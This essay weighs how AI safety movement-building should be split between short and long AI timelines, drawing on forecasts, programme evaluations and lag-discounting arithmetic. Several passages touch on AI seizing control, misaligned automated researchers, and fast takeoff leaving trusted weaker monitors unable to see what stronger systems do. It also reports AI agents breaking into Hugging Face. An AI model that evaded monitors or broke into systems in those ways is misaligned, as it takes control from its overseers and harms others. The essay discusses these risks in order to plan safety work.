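# Dividing AI safety movement-building between short and long AI timelines

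## What is being divided, and between which futures?

AI safety is the field that works to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe, either by escaping human control or by being used to do great harm. AI safety movement-building enlarges that field by bringing in people, skills, money, organisations and public support. Movement-builders have small budgets and few experienced mentors, and they do not know when the systems they worry about will arrive. If those systems arrive within two or three years, a hire or a campaign this month may matter more than anything movement-builders do later. If they take twenty years, a student who joins a reading group today could be running a research institute by then. With each grant and programme, funders, career advisers and organisers choose which of these futures to prepare for, whether or not they describe it that way.

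### Building the movement and doing the work

Much movement-building follows a person's path into the field. Student groups hold discussions at universities. Introductory courses, often online and part-time, cover the main arguments and technical problems. Fellowships pay participants to do research or policy work under a mentor for a few months. Mid-career recruitment targets people who already have a skill the field lacks, such as security engineers or civil servants, and has to change what they work on more than train them. Organisers also start new organisations, which give newcomers somewhere to work, and run public campaigns aimed at voters and politicians. The part of movement-building that targets professionals is called field-building.

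Direct work is the research, policy and engineering that reduces the risk itself, such as finding ways to check whether a model is deceiving its developers, or drafting a law that requires companies to test for it. It overlaps with movement-building, since a fellow may write a useful paper, and a senior researcher who mentors five fellows gives up some of her own research. But most movement-building reduces risk only through the direct work or political pressure that it later makes possible, so it has a payoff lag, the time between an effort and its useful result. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, recalls that when he first met Allan Dafoe he did not know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", the field Dafoe was trying to found. Ten years later the field has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want their help.

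That lag is why dates matter so much to movement-builders. Someone who expects AI to transform the world by 2028 will want to move experienced people into urgent jobs and press governments to act this year, while someone who expects it in 2045 has time to train doctoral students, start new research fields and build institutions that take a decade to earn a reputation.

### Timelines as a spread of probabilities

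Transformative AI is AI that can change civilisation dramatically, for instance by doubling the pace of technological progress. Many people instead talk about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans at most intellectual work, or superintelligence, which far exceeds humans, and they set different thresholds for each. A person's "AI timelines" are their beliefs about when AI will reach such a threshold. These beliefs are better expressed as a probability distribution over many possible years than as a single year.

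Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, is well known for expecting powerful AI soon. Early in 2026 he published his forecast for when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. He considered 2028 the single most likely year, but gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. His median, the year by which he thought arrival as likely as not, was 2030. His 10th percentile was 2027 and his 90th was after 2050, so a plan made for 2030 would fit few of the futures he considered possible. By US presidential term, he put 28% on the current term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after that and 24% on everything later.

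With a distribution in hand, the choice between futures takes a simple form. The value of aiming a unit of effort at a scenario *s* is

value(*s*) = P(*s*) × L(*s*)

where P(*s*) is the probability of the scenario and L(*s*) is the leverage there, meaning the good that the effort does if that scenario turns out to be the true one. Leverage takes in a good deal. It is higher where a scenario is neglected, that is, where little total effort will have gone into it by the time it matters. It is close to zero for an effort whose payoff lag outlasts the scenario, and high where early recruits have time to bring in others. Some work aimed at one scenario also stays useful in another, a share known as transfer, and a full account of an activity adds up its probability-weighted good across all the scenarios.

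Even with the simple formula, a disagreement about dates becomes a disagreement about priorities. Ord puts about a one in five chance on transformative AI within five years. On his odds, effort aimed at those five years is the better choice only if it would do more than four times as much good, if AI arrives in that period, as effort aimed at later years would do if AI arrives later. For someone who puts the chance at one in two, the early effort only has to do more good than the later effort.

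### Where forecasts stood in late 2026

Published forecasts differ by more than twenty years, partly because people are forecasting different things. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean comparison of AI forecasts, points out that Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* ended its predictions with "AGI 2027" but didn't define AGI, so nobody will be able to judge a year later whether the prediction was right. Other forecasters do define their terms. The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo belongs to, uses the milestones set out by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gave his latest date in an interview covered by Tom's Guide in *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Metaculus (July 2026) pools its users' forecasts on a list of AGI questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute surveys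 a standing panel of experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records on geopolitical questions.

| Forecaster | What arrives | When | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI researchers so good that a company would rather keep them alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI | 2027 | November 2026 |
| AI Futures Project | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 | November 2026 |
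| Hassabis | Human-level AGI | 2028 or 2029 | Second half of 2026 |
| Greenblatt | Full automation of AI research and development | 25% within 2.5 years, 50% within 5 | Early 2026 |
| Metaculus, weaker question | One system that passes a Turing test, two written tests and a video-game test | August 2028 | July 2026 |
| Metaculus, stronger question | One system that passes a long, adversarial Turing test, assembles a model car and clears knowledge and programming tests | October 2032 | July 2026 |
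| Ord | AI that could take over the world if its aims were wrong, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years | Early 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | AI that outdoes top-tenth professionals at 90% of non-physical work for at most five times the human cost | Median 2050 | April–May 2026 |

The 2050 median in the last row is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the panel's median member thought 80% likely (Forecasting Research Institute, "Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines", June 2026).

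The first two rows are very recent. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, Kokotajlo moved his median for an earlier milestone (AI that a company would keep rather than all its human software engineers) from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the group barely changed its dates. In November all its forecasters came to expect the automated researcher in 2027, and Eli Lifland's median moved there from about 2030.

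The main cause was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is an independent organisation that measures what AI systems can do. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI*, its staff spent 11 weeks with internal data from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, though the true figure might be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

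*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why a doubling in the pace of progress moved so many people. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Models improve through more computing power and better algorithms, so if overall progress doubles while computing power grows at its old rate, algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. Better algorithms come from researchers' labour and the computing power they use for experiments. On a simple model in which those two count about equally, effective labour must have grown by the square of the speed-up in algorithmic progress, or four to nine times. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster, and Cotra's final, very uncertain guess is about ten times. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve. If better models then speed up the making of their successors,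 the process feeds itself, which is known as recursive self-improvement.

Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic used its right to redact to remove most of the evidence that METR's staff had found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80%. On the other side, Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI, and finds that the real tasks AI completes are far shorter than forecasts drawn from benchmarks imply. He argues that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data, because the company has not released the same detail, so his findings and METR's come from different firms and could both be right. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, welcomes the shift towards earlier dates but puts the chance of the automated researcher in 2027 at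 somewhat under 50%.

The older, slower forecasts may deserve less weight now. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most, AI experts less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Eighteen months is a short period for judging forecasts that run for decades. Still, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered half a year before METR published, and its median now looks more likely to be too late than too early. Greenblatt's odds are probably out of date too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Hassabis's statements call for caution for a different reason, since he has acknowledged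 that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take notice.

The November forecast is conditional in a way that matters especially to movement-builders. Since Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project has forecast what happens if developers go as fast as is technically feasible. Part of the movement is trying to prevent that pace, so the group's dates assume that those efforts fail. Campaigners who read the dates as unconditional predictions overlook the chance that their campaigns will succeed.

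### How "short" and "long" changed their meaning

Around 2015, people who said transformative AI would arrive "soon" meant within about twenty years, and most thought even that unlikely. Helen Toner, a specialist in AI policy, has described how the terms have changed since then. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, short timelines meant roughly ten to twenty years, and long timelines meant that AGI was at least thirty years away, if it came this century at all. In early 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly arrive by 2030. Many people now known for long timelines expect human-level AI in ten or twenty years, which would once have counted as a short timeline. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, became a standard example of someone with long timelines when his median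 estimate for the full automation of remote work was 2045.

The forecasts have changed as fast as the words. Within five years, the average Metaculus forecast for AGI went from about fifty years away to about five. Katja Grace and colleagues asked thousands of AI researchers, in 2022 and again in 2023, when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The expected wait shrank by about 30% between the two surveys.

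Readers of older advice on movement-building have to correct for this. A writer in 2016 who urged patience because timelines were long may have had the 2050s in mind. Here, counting from late 2026, short timelines mean arrival within about five years, medium timelines five to fifteen, and long timelines anything later. By that measure, the AI Futures Project's forecast is short, Ord's median is medium, and the Forecasting Research Institute's is long.

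### The deadline may come first

The last chance to influence events may not coincide with the arrival of transformative AI. Kokotajlo has urged planners to think instead about the "point of no return", which Mowshowitz defines as the time after which human decisions can, for practical purposes, no longer change the outcome. Mowshowitz lists it as one of several milestones, along with the arrival of particular capabilities, AI taking over AI research, and a visible takeover. These could be years apart.

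The point of no return could arrive early. Lifland and colleagues think that companies are not on track to align an automated researcher, meaning to give it aims that match their own. A company that used a misaligned one to build its successors could lose control while the outside world still looked much as it does now. They also think that if an American company trained an automated researcher soon, China could probably steal the training recipe, and perhaps the model itself. An American pause would then bind only some of the developers who mattered. Lifland has said he is very worried that humanity may lose control of its future within three to twelve months. But people use "losing control" for anything from extinction to a gradual decline in human influence, and a gradual decline has no clear date. If AI spreads slowly and institutions keep working, the point of no return could also fall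 well after AI becomes transformative.

Ord chose his loose definition of transformative AI with this deadline in mind. One critic objected that nobody could verify when AI became able to take over the world, and asked for a measurable milestone. Ord replied that he wanted to know the date by which people must have had their impact, for example by when researchers must have solved alignment or governments must have paused development. A milestone such as the automation of 99% of remote jobs would need a second forecast to connect it with that date, and the answer might depend on how hard the last 1% of jobs were to automate.

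The choice of deadline can matter a lot for a slow project. Suppose a fellowship programme needs two and a half years to produce useful researchers. By Greenblatt's odds, it has a 25% chance of being too late if the deadline is the full automation of AI research. If the point of no return comes two and a half years before that, the chance rises to 50%.

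## How long does movement-building take to pay off?

That fellowship and its figure of two and a half years were hypothetical. In practice, movement-building takes anywhere from a few months to well over a decade to pay off, and much of the difference comes from how far along people are when a movement-builder reaches them. Short lags are better documented because most programmes are young, and the programmes have usually measured the lags themselves.

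### One recruit, eight years

*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) tells the stories of eight people whose work Asya Bergal thinks is important, including Marius Hobbhahn, who founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Bergal works on the movement-building team at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which funds efforts to produce careers like these.

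Somebody handed Hobbhahn *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book about the dangers of AI that surpasses humans, in his first week at university in 2015. He studied cognitive science and computer science, then took a master's and started a PhD in machine learning, all to prepare for AI safety work. In 2022 he began doing grant-funded safety research on the side. Early in 2023 he paused the PhD and joined MATS, a full-time research fellowship. He concluded that deception was the biggest problem and that nobody was building tests for it, so he founded Apollo.

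That result came eight years after someone gave Hobbhahn the book, but only a few months after MATS. Hobbhahn has said that Apollo would not exist without MATS, but MATS could have an effect so quickly only because he had already spent seven years studying. When a programme reports a short lag, it has often built on earlier work by others that took much longer to pay off.

A newcomer today can follow a more direct route, with a separate organisation running each step. BlueDot Impact teaches introductory courses online. ML4Good (2026) runs short residential camps for about twenty people, who must already have taken a first step such as a BlueDot course. Kairos runs SPAR, which gives beginners a part-time research project under a mentor. The next step is a full-time fellowship, such as MATS or the three-month AI policy fellowship that GovAI's *Winter Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* describes.

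| Step | Time it takes |
|---|---|
| Introductory course | 25–40 hours, in one week or spread over several |
| Camp | 8 days |
| Part-time research project | 3 months, at 5–20 hours a week |
| Full-time fellowship | 3 months; MATS keeps some fellows for 6 more |
| Most important results | 6–18 months after the fellowship |

The last row is an estimate by Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, from the discussion under Thomas-Walters (2026), *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* It refers to new research organisations, leading jobs and research that defines a field.

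The teaching takes six or seven months if done back to back, and the results follow one to two years after the first course. Few people get through without delays. Kidd applied unsuccessfully to two research institutes before he joined the MATS pilot. Chris Clay, who compiled profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships, found that 11% did another fellowship afterwards. Allowing for waiting and rejections, one and a half to three years seems a fair estimate for a capable student who starts with only a course.

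When Kairos started in mid-2024, its staff guessed that their most promising participants would take one to three years to have an impact. Kairos (2026) now estimates five to nine months, mainly because people feel more urgency. Some have dropped out of university or left well-paid jobs to get into the field sooner.

This estimate probably describes only the quickest recruits. By "most promising" Kairos means roughly the top tenth of SPAR participants and the top 30% in its programme for student organisers. It doesn't say how many people it timed, and it made the estimate itself, in a post announcing $50 million of new funding and ten job openings. Including recent participants also makes any programme look fast, because only the quickest of those who joined last spring have had time to find jobs, and the rest won't show up for another year or two. Finding a job also isn't the same as doing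 useful work. In the LessWrong discussion of Bergal's post, one commenter agreed that nobody needs five years of research experience to contribute, but expected that newcomers without some minimum of knowledge would soon be doing work that an AI agent could do instead.

### Schools and universities

Coefficient Giving surveyed people in 2020 and 2023 about how they came to do their current work. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* reports on the first survey. The foundation invited people whom its staff and advisers expected to have especially valuable careers, and 217 replied. Most were doing, or interested in, work on the long-term future, which includes AI safety. On average, they had first come across effective altruism (the movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources) or related ideas at age 20, and 9% had done so by 16. On average, they said 16 would have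 been the best age for them to first come across these ideas.

Undergraduate outreach may take no longer to pay off than the one and a half to three years above, because a twenty-year-old in a student group can take a course and do a part-time project before graduating. Outreach to sixteen-year-olds normally takes five years or more, since they usually still have to finish school and a first degree. The respondents who wished they had heard earlier were judging what would have been best for their own careers, and they answered in 2020, when five years seemed a smaller share of the time left.

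In the 2023 survey, 329 people answered an open-ended question about the four biggest influences on their careers. Of these, 25% named a university group, 20% named the careers adviser 80,000 Hours and 12% named effective altruism conferences. Only 2% named MATS, though it was then less than two years old. Sixty percent named something that Bergal's team was funding. The foundation ran both surveys partly to evaluate its own grants, and chose whom to ask. Rose acknowledges that the data are mostly about success stories. Student groups mattered to people who ended up in the field, but the surveys don't show how many students a group must reach for each one who enters it, which a funder would also want to know.

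### What courses and fellowships have measured

A course that BlueDot's founders taught in 2022, before BlueDot existed, comes closer to supplying it. They admitted 342 of 450 applicants and later used online profiles and a January 2024 survey to find out what all 342 were doing. At the start, 18 (5%) were working on AI safety. Two years later, 123 (37%) were.

Of the 105 people who moved into the field, 85 had already said on the application form that they wanted to work in AI safety. The organisers think the course only got them there sooner or made them better at it. The other 20 had shown no interest in such a career, and the organisers believe most of them would not be in the field otherwise. The course cost £440 a student, or about £150,000 in all, which is roughly £1,400 for each person who moved into the field, or £7,500 for each of the 20. Neither figure includes the students' own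 time or the fellowships that many of them probably took next.

AI Safety Camp, which puts beginners into research teams for a few weeks, told donors that each new researcher costs $12,000 to $30,000. That was a preliminary result from an outside review it had commissioned, Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*. In the review, Holton and Yagudin estimate that 5–10% of participants plausibly become AI safety researchers. They disclose that Arb's directors, including Yagudin, had attended the camp and have friends in the community. BlueDot's course looks several times cheaper if all 105 people count. If only the 20 count, 6% of its students changed direction because of it, which is close to the camp's 5–10%, and the gap in cost is much smaller.

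BlueDot now advertises that 25% of graduates get "impactful roles" within six months. This claim is much harder to use because BlueDot does not define such a role or say how many graduates it counted. If the figure includes people who already had such jobs when they enrolled, it overstates the effect of the course.

In 2024 MATS surveyed people from its first four cohorts, who had finished between about six months and two years earlier. It got 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. Of those who replied, 49% were working or interning in AI alignment or AI control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Together that is 78%, but people with good news are more likely to answer a survey. If none of the people who didn't reply were in the field, the share would be 36%.

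MATS (2026) ran a second survey in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies. Its results by cohort, which cover 106 of those people, give a rough idea of how long research takes to appear. Grouped by date, they look like this:

| When the fellowship took place | Respondents | Had published anything | Had a paper at a top conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 to summer 2024 | 43 | 79% | 47% |
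| Winter 2024–25 | 30 | 73% | 30% |
| Summer 2025 | 33 | 36% | 18% |

Most fellows seem to publish something within about half a year, while a top conference paper takes a year or two, which fits Kidd's estimate of 6 to 18 months for the bigger results. But the groups are small, and MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni are more likely to respond. MATS's employment figures look less reliable. In the newest cohort, 94% said they worked at an AI safety organisation, yet 100% also counted as working at a frontier AI company, and the written summary gives lower numbers than the table.

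### Would they have come anyway?

Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, checked what 17 talent programmes publish about their results. None had followed up the people it rejected or used any other comparison group. Two reported their survey response rates, and one reported a full cost per outcome. ML4Good, which was not among the 17, responded with its own assessment and promised to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

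The gap matters because people who apply to these programmes are already interested. In the 2024 MATS survey, 30% said they would have taken part without any stipend, and Thomas-Walters suspects that such keen people would have entered the field anyway. Kidd replies that getting strong people into AI safety faster is the main goal of MATS. Evidence from his own programme suggests the gain is often modest. 10% of alumni said MATS brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% said by one to six months.

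A fellowship that brings someone into the field six months early adds six months of work, whether AI arrives in three years or thirty. A programme that recruits someone who would never have joined adds all the years that person works in the field. So a school talk with a lag of eight years could easily be worth more than a fellowship with a lag of one, if the talk produces an additional researcher and the fellowship only brings one in sooner.

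Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who barely got in with those who barely missed out, eighteen months after the decision. Programmes already hold the application scores, and anyone can look up careers online, though the programmes would need a legal basis for reusing the data. Most cohorts are too small to study alone, so several programmes would have to pool their records. Someone who works with ML4Good raised the main objection, that the camps exist mostly for the three best people in a group of fifteen, who often go on to achieve more than the other twelve together, and that a comparison at the cut-off would miss them. Thomas-Walters answered that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, which is plausible, but nobody has data to settle it. She accepts that her design would measure the effect only on applicants near the cut-off. That would help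 a funder decide whether to pay for a few more places, but it is less useful for deciding whether a programme should exist.

### Careers that start later or climb slowly

Mid-career recruits should start contributing soonest, since they already have a skill. GovAI's three-month fellowship accepts established professionals who are new to the field, and BlueDot offers people grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to leave their jobs and move into the field. Kairos has found that short in-person workshops are the best way to get people who already know about AI safety to commit. A notice period, a fellowship and a job search could fit inside a year, but none of these organisations has published how long its mid-career recruits took.

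Graduate degrees take longer to produce results, though not as long as their length suggests. A comment on the model in *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* counts a PhD as five years, with the early years less productive than the last. A student who publishes in the second year contributes research well before graduating. Some students leave partway, as Hobbhahn did, and one MATS alumnus paused a PhD to join a safety team at Anthropic.

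Political careers produce fewer early results. Someone who runs for a local council hoping to reach national office may spend ten years or more with little influence over AI. Needing citizenship first adds several years. Advisers and civil servants can be useful sooner, but one MATS alumnus in US government policy reported mainly building up experience. Nobody has tracked a group of such people over time, so any figure for them is a guess.

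### Organisations, fields, books and campaigns

New organisations can produce results quickly. Stanford students started MATS alongside their studies, and its first cohort met in the winter of 2021–22. Its tenth cohort, in the summer of 2026, had about 120 fellows. When Kairos was about two years old, it counted about 80 people who had moved into full-time safety jobs after its programmes. Its staff used an AI agent to find them, then checked each one by hand. These examples are subject to survivorship bias, because organisations that folded don't publish retrospectives.

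Ord's examples took longer to pay off, and they are the usual argument for patience. In 2009 he and Will MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members promise to donate part of their income to effective charities. Seventeen years later, more than 10,000 people have joined, and Ord believes it has done thousands of times as much good as he could have done by donating on his own. AI governance took about ten years to grow from Allan Dafoe's idea to a field with hundreds of practitioners.

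Both projects could produce results sooner than that. Members of Giving What We Can could donate from the start, and Dafoe's early colleagues could advise governments while the field was still tiny. Most of the benefit took seventeen years to build up in one case and ten in the other, so an early arrival of transformative AI would have reduced what both projects achieved without eliminating it. Ord also chose these cases from memory, because they worked. They are good evidence that slow projects can have enormous benefits, but little evidence of how often this happens.

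Authors can do very little to make a book have an effect sooner. Ord estimates that it takes about five years to plan a book, win a contract, write it, publish it and wait a year or more for readers to act on it. He nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, his book on threats to humanity's survival, because he feared that AGI might arrive first. Two of the eight people in Bergal's collection mention the book, and 12 of the 329 respondents to the 2023 survey named Ord's writing among their main influences. Readers who change careers because of a book also need time to train, so seven years may be more realistic for a book meant to recruit researchers.

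Public campaigns are the hardest activity to time. Interest can jump within months, as when SPAR received 2,400 applications in one round and 6,000 in the next, six months later, though Kairos says that strong applications rose less steeply. Many applicants mentioned recent news, such as OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. Campaigners can't control when such news happens. Election campaigns have a known end date, and Kairos has seen more of its people canvassing for candidates who care about AI safety, but the laws those candidates might pass could take years more.

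### What the wait costs

To turn a lag into a discount, multiply the value a project would have if it were certain to finish in time by the chance that it does:

value kept = naive value × (1 − *F*(*L*))

Here *L* is the lag in years and *F*(*L*) is the probability that transformative AI arrives within *L* years. Ord makes this adjustment for his next book. He gives a one-in-five chance of arrival within five years, so a five-year project keeps 80% of its naive value. Greenblatt gives even odds that AI research will be automated within five years, and with that estimate the project keeps half.

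The table below applies the formula to Ord's forecast and to Kokotajlo's, both counted from early 2026.

| Lag | Example | Kept on Ord's forecast | Kept on Kokotajlo's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Fellowship for someone with the skills already | 97% | 90% |
| 3 years | Student taken from a first course to useful research | 90% | 72% |
| 5 years | Book, or a PhD | 80% | 46% |
| 10 years | New research field | 59% | 27% |

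Ord's figures for three and five years, and Kokotajlo's for one and three, follow from probabilities they stated. The other figures are linear interpolations between the nearest dates for which they gave probabilities. Kokotajlo has since moved his forecasts earlier, so the figures in his column would now be lower.

The discounts for slower projects are smaller than many people would expect. On Ord's forecast, a five-year project beats a one-year project if it would do at least 1.2 times as much good when it finishes in time. On Kokotajlo's forecast, a five-year project has to do about twice as much good, and a ten-year project a little over three times as much. Ord points out that a person's best option is often several times better than their next best. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to pay off would be right to stick with it about half the time, even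 after allowing for how neglected AI safety is now.

The formula assumes that a project loses all its value if transformative AI arrives before it pays off, and none if AI arrives any time after. This undervalues a PhD in which the student publishes along the way, and overvalues an organisation that opens within a year but expects to do most of its good over the next twenty. The table also counts the years until transformative AI arrives, but there may be an earlier point of no return. If that point comes two years before arrival, a five-year project has the same chance of paying off in time as the table gives a seven-year one, and keeps about 71% of its value on Ord's forecast and 37% on Kokotajlo's.

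## Why might early scenarios deserve more effort than their probability suggests?

The discount for lag accounts for the chance that a project finishes too late, but it assumes that a project finished in time does the same good whichever year AI arrives. Many people who work on AI safety think a month of well-aimed work would achieve much more if transformative AI arrived in 2029 than if it arrived in 2045, and that early scenarios should therefore get more effort than their probability alone would justify.

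Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research made the current version of this case in early 2026. He was replying to Ord, who had argued in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* for planning across a wide range of dates. Greenblatt agreed that the range is wide but still thought most people in the field should focus on short timelines. In his view, early scenarios are more neglected, easier to plan for and more dangerous, and people think better about things that are close. He also expects work aimed at early dates to stay useful if AI arrives later.

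### Fewer people, and only the ones here now

If transformative AI arrives in 2031, only safety work finished by then can help. If it arrives in 2041, people have ten more years to work, probably in a larger field. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimated that the number of people working full-time on AI safety grew from about 400 in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025, or roughly 40% a year. The table compares how much work the field would do over the next fifteen years and the next five at various steady growth rates.

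| Growth per year | Work over 15 years ÷ work over 5 years |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3 |
| 10% | 5 |
| 20% | 10 |
| 40% | 35 |

The last row is probably too high, because 40% growth for fifteen years would produce a field of about 170,000 people. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill estimate that the effective altruism community has grown 10–25% a year and think a similar pace could last another decade or two. At those rates, the later scenario would receive five to thirteen times as much work as the early one. Governments and philanthropists would also have longer to notice the danger and start spending.

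Later researchers will also have better tools. A probe launched towards Alpha Centauri in 2025 would probably arrive after one launched in 2040, because engines will improve in the meantime. *you should delay engineering heavy research* applies the same reasoning to technical safety work, and recommends postponing big projects unless there is a clear reason to do them now. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt expects AI will soon often complete many weeks of safety research without help, if someone specifies the work well. Researchers in an early scenario would have some of this AI labour, but for a much shorter time.

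Cotton-Barratt (2015) pointed out in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that only people working now can help in an early scenario. Someone with fifteen working years ahead of her can spend the first five on early scenarios and, if AI hasn't arrived, still have ten left for later ones. If she spends those five years preparing for 2041 and AI arrives in 2031, she can't get them back. Delaney calls this option value in *What timelines to act on*. He also notes that some plans for later dates, including community-building, are an exception because they take years, and working faster at the end can't make up for lost time.

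### Which companies, which politicians

We can picture a world in which transformative AI arrives soon more easily than one in which it arrives later. Ord expects that if it came in 2028, the United States would have the same president, and the main companies and technologies would be much the same as today's. By 2035 there would have been two more presidential elections. A financial crash could have ruined today's leading AI companies, and American limits on chip exports could have pushed China into building a better chip industry. Nine years before Ord wrote, nobody had built a large language model or published the transformer design behind today's models, and he sees no reason to expect less change in the next nine years.

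Taylor and MacAskill consider three dates for the full automation of AI research. If it happens in 2027, one of today's leading American companies would very likely achieve it first, mostly through better software, and governments would have adopted little AI. If it happens in 2035, there is a substantial possibility that China would lead. If it happens in 2045, they consider China and the United States about equally likely to lead.

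In *AI Strategy Nearcasting*, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, argued for asking what people should do if transformative AI arrived in a world much like the present one. He called this nearcasting, and his reason for it was that actions that help in one future can do harm in another. For example, someone who mainly fears that a reckless company will win the AI race may want to fund a careful company so that it stays ahead, while someone who mainly fears the race itself may think that funding is dangerous. When the companies are named and the government is known, planners can at least argue about a particular case. Karnofsky accepts that people are arguably quite bad at reasoning about hypothetical futures, including near ones.

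Early scenarios are easier to foresee, which matters more for some kinds of work than for others. A researcher who designs a safety test for the AI of 2040 has to guess how that AI will work, and may guess wrong. A movement-builder who helps a student get a master's degree in public policy takes less risk, because the graduate can apply the skill to whatever government and technology exist at the time. Trevor Levin draws this contrast in a 2026 essay on leverage and timelines. He thinks both kinds of work are less valuable for later scenarios, which will have plenty of other people working on them, but that only the research is also hard to target. General recruitment therefore loses less value than research does when it is aimed at a distant date.

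### Where the danger is concentrated

Taylor and MacAskill expect a higher risk of AI seizing control if AI arrives early, because they expect a faster takeoff. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from matching human researchers to far surpassing them. One reason to link early arrival with fast takeoff is that AI can improve software more quickly than it can build chip factories, and will probably automate software work first. Another is that if AI is hard to improve, it will both arrive later and improve more slowly after it arrives.

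A fast takeoff is dangerous partly because developers' most practical plans for staying in control use weaker AI systems that people trust to watch, test and train the stronger ones. If the stronger systems improve within weeks, the trusted ones may be too far behind to notice what the stronger ones are doing. Officials would also have less time to react.

Delaney shows how this can concentrate the danger in a small part of the probability. Suppose early arrival has a 20% chance and carries a 40% risk of catastrophe, while later arrival has an 80% chance and carries a 5% risk. The early scenario then contributes 8 percentage points of catastrophe risk and the later one 4, so two-thirds of the total danger lies in the early scenario. This result depends on the later risk being fairly low. If the two risks were 90% and 80%, the early scenario would hold only 22% of the danger, barely more than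 its 20% share of the probability.

A greater danger makes work more valuable only if the work can reduce it. Greenblatt thinks riskier worlds offer more leverage for most kinds of work, but says this depends on his own estimates of the risk. Taylor and MacAskill also mention a reason why AI could be safer if it arrives early. Today's models get a detailed grasp of human values from being trained on human writing, and AI that arrives early would probably be trained this way too. Later systems might learn mainly by trial and error, as game-playing programs do, and it might be harder to give them human aims.

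### Thinking about something concrete

Greenblatt's last reason is that he expects people to reason better, with fewer biases, about events a few years away than about events in the distant future. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, describes a related change in the field, from years of frustrating theory with little feedback to a supply of well-defined projects that are ready to start. A newcomer with a definite task can find out within months whether she is any good at it. But most of that benefit comes from having capable AI systems to study, so she would have it whether transformative AI was three years away or fifteen. I would give this argument much less weight than the arguments from neglect or foreseeability.

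In 2015 Cotton-Barratt thought psychology might lead people to work too much or too little on early scenarios. People like problems that are close and concrete, which could draw them to early scenarios, but they also fear looking silly. Even if someone is right to give AI a 1% chance of arriving soon, in most of the 99% of cases where it doesn't, the chance will seem in hindsight to have been practically zero, and a career spent on it will look wasted. He guessed that this fear was the stronger influence and that early scenarios therefore got too little work. His guess was about his colleagues at a time when few people expected AI soon, and it may no longer hold.

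Levin tried to estimate the combined effect of neglect and foreseeability. Taking AI's arrival between 2029 and 2036 as the baseline, he counts work as three times as effective if AI arrives earlier and a third as effective if it arrives later. He borrowed these figures from a survey that asked a slightly different question, and says they may be totally wrong. Cotton-Barratt's report takes longer to reach a number, but readers can see how it was derived.

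### Why neglect should matter at all

The neglect argument for early scenarios depends on how fast additional work loses value. If every extra person-year were worth the same, it wouldn't matter that an early scenario gets fewer of them. In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, written for the Global Priorities Project, Cotton-Barratt derived a claim about this rate, starting from how little people know about hard problems.

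He considers problems that people need to solve only once, such as building an economical fusion reactor or writing down a concrete description of human values. Suppose each takes some amount of work *D* to solve, and any smaller amount achieves nothing. Nobody knows *D*, or even how many digits it has. As a rough test of such ignorance, he suggests that no tenfold range, such as 1,000 to 10,000 person-years, should have more than about a 30% chance of containing *D*.

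The simplest way to represent this is to treat each tenfold range as equally likely, between a lowest plausible difficulty *x* and a highest plausible difficulty *y*. The chance that a total effort *z* is enough is then

chance(*z*) = ln(*z*/*x*) / ln(*y*/*x*)

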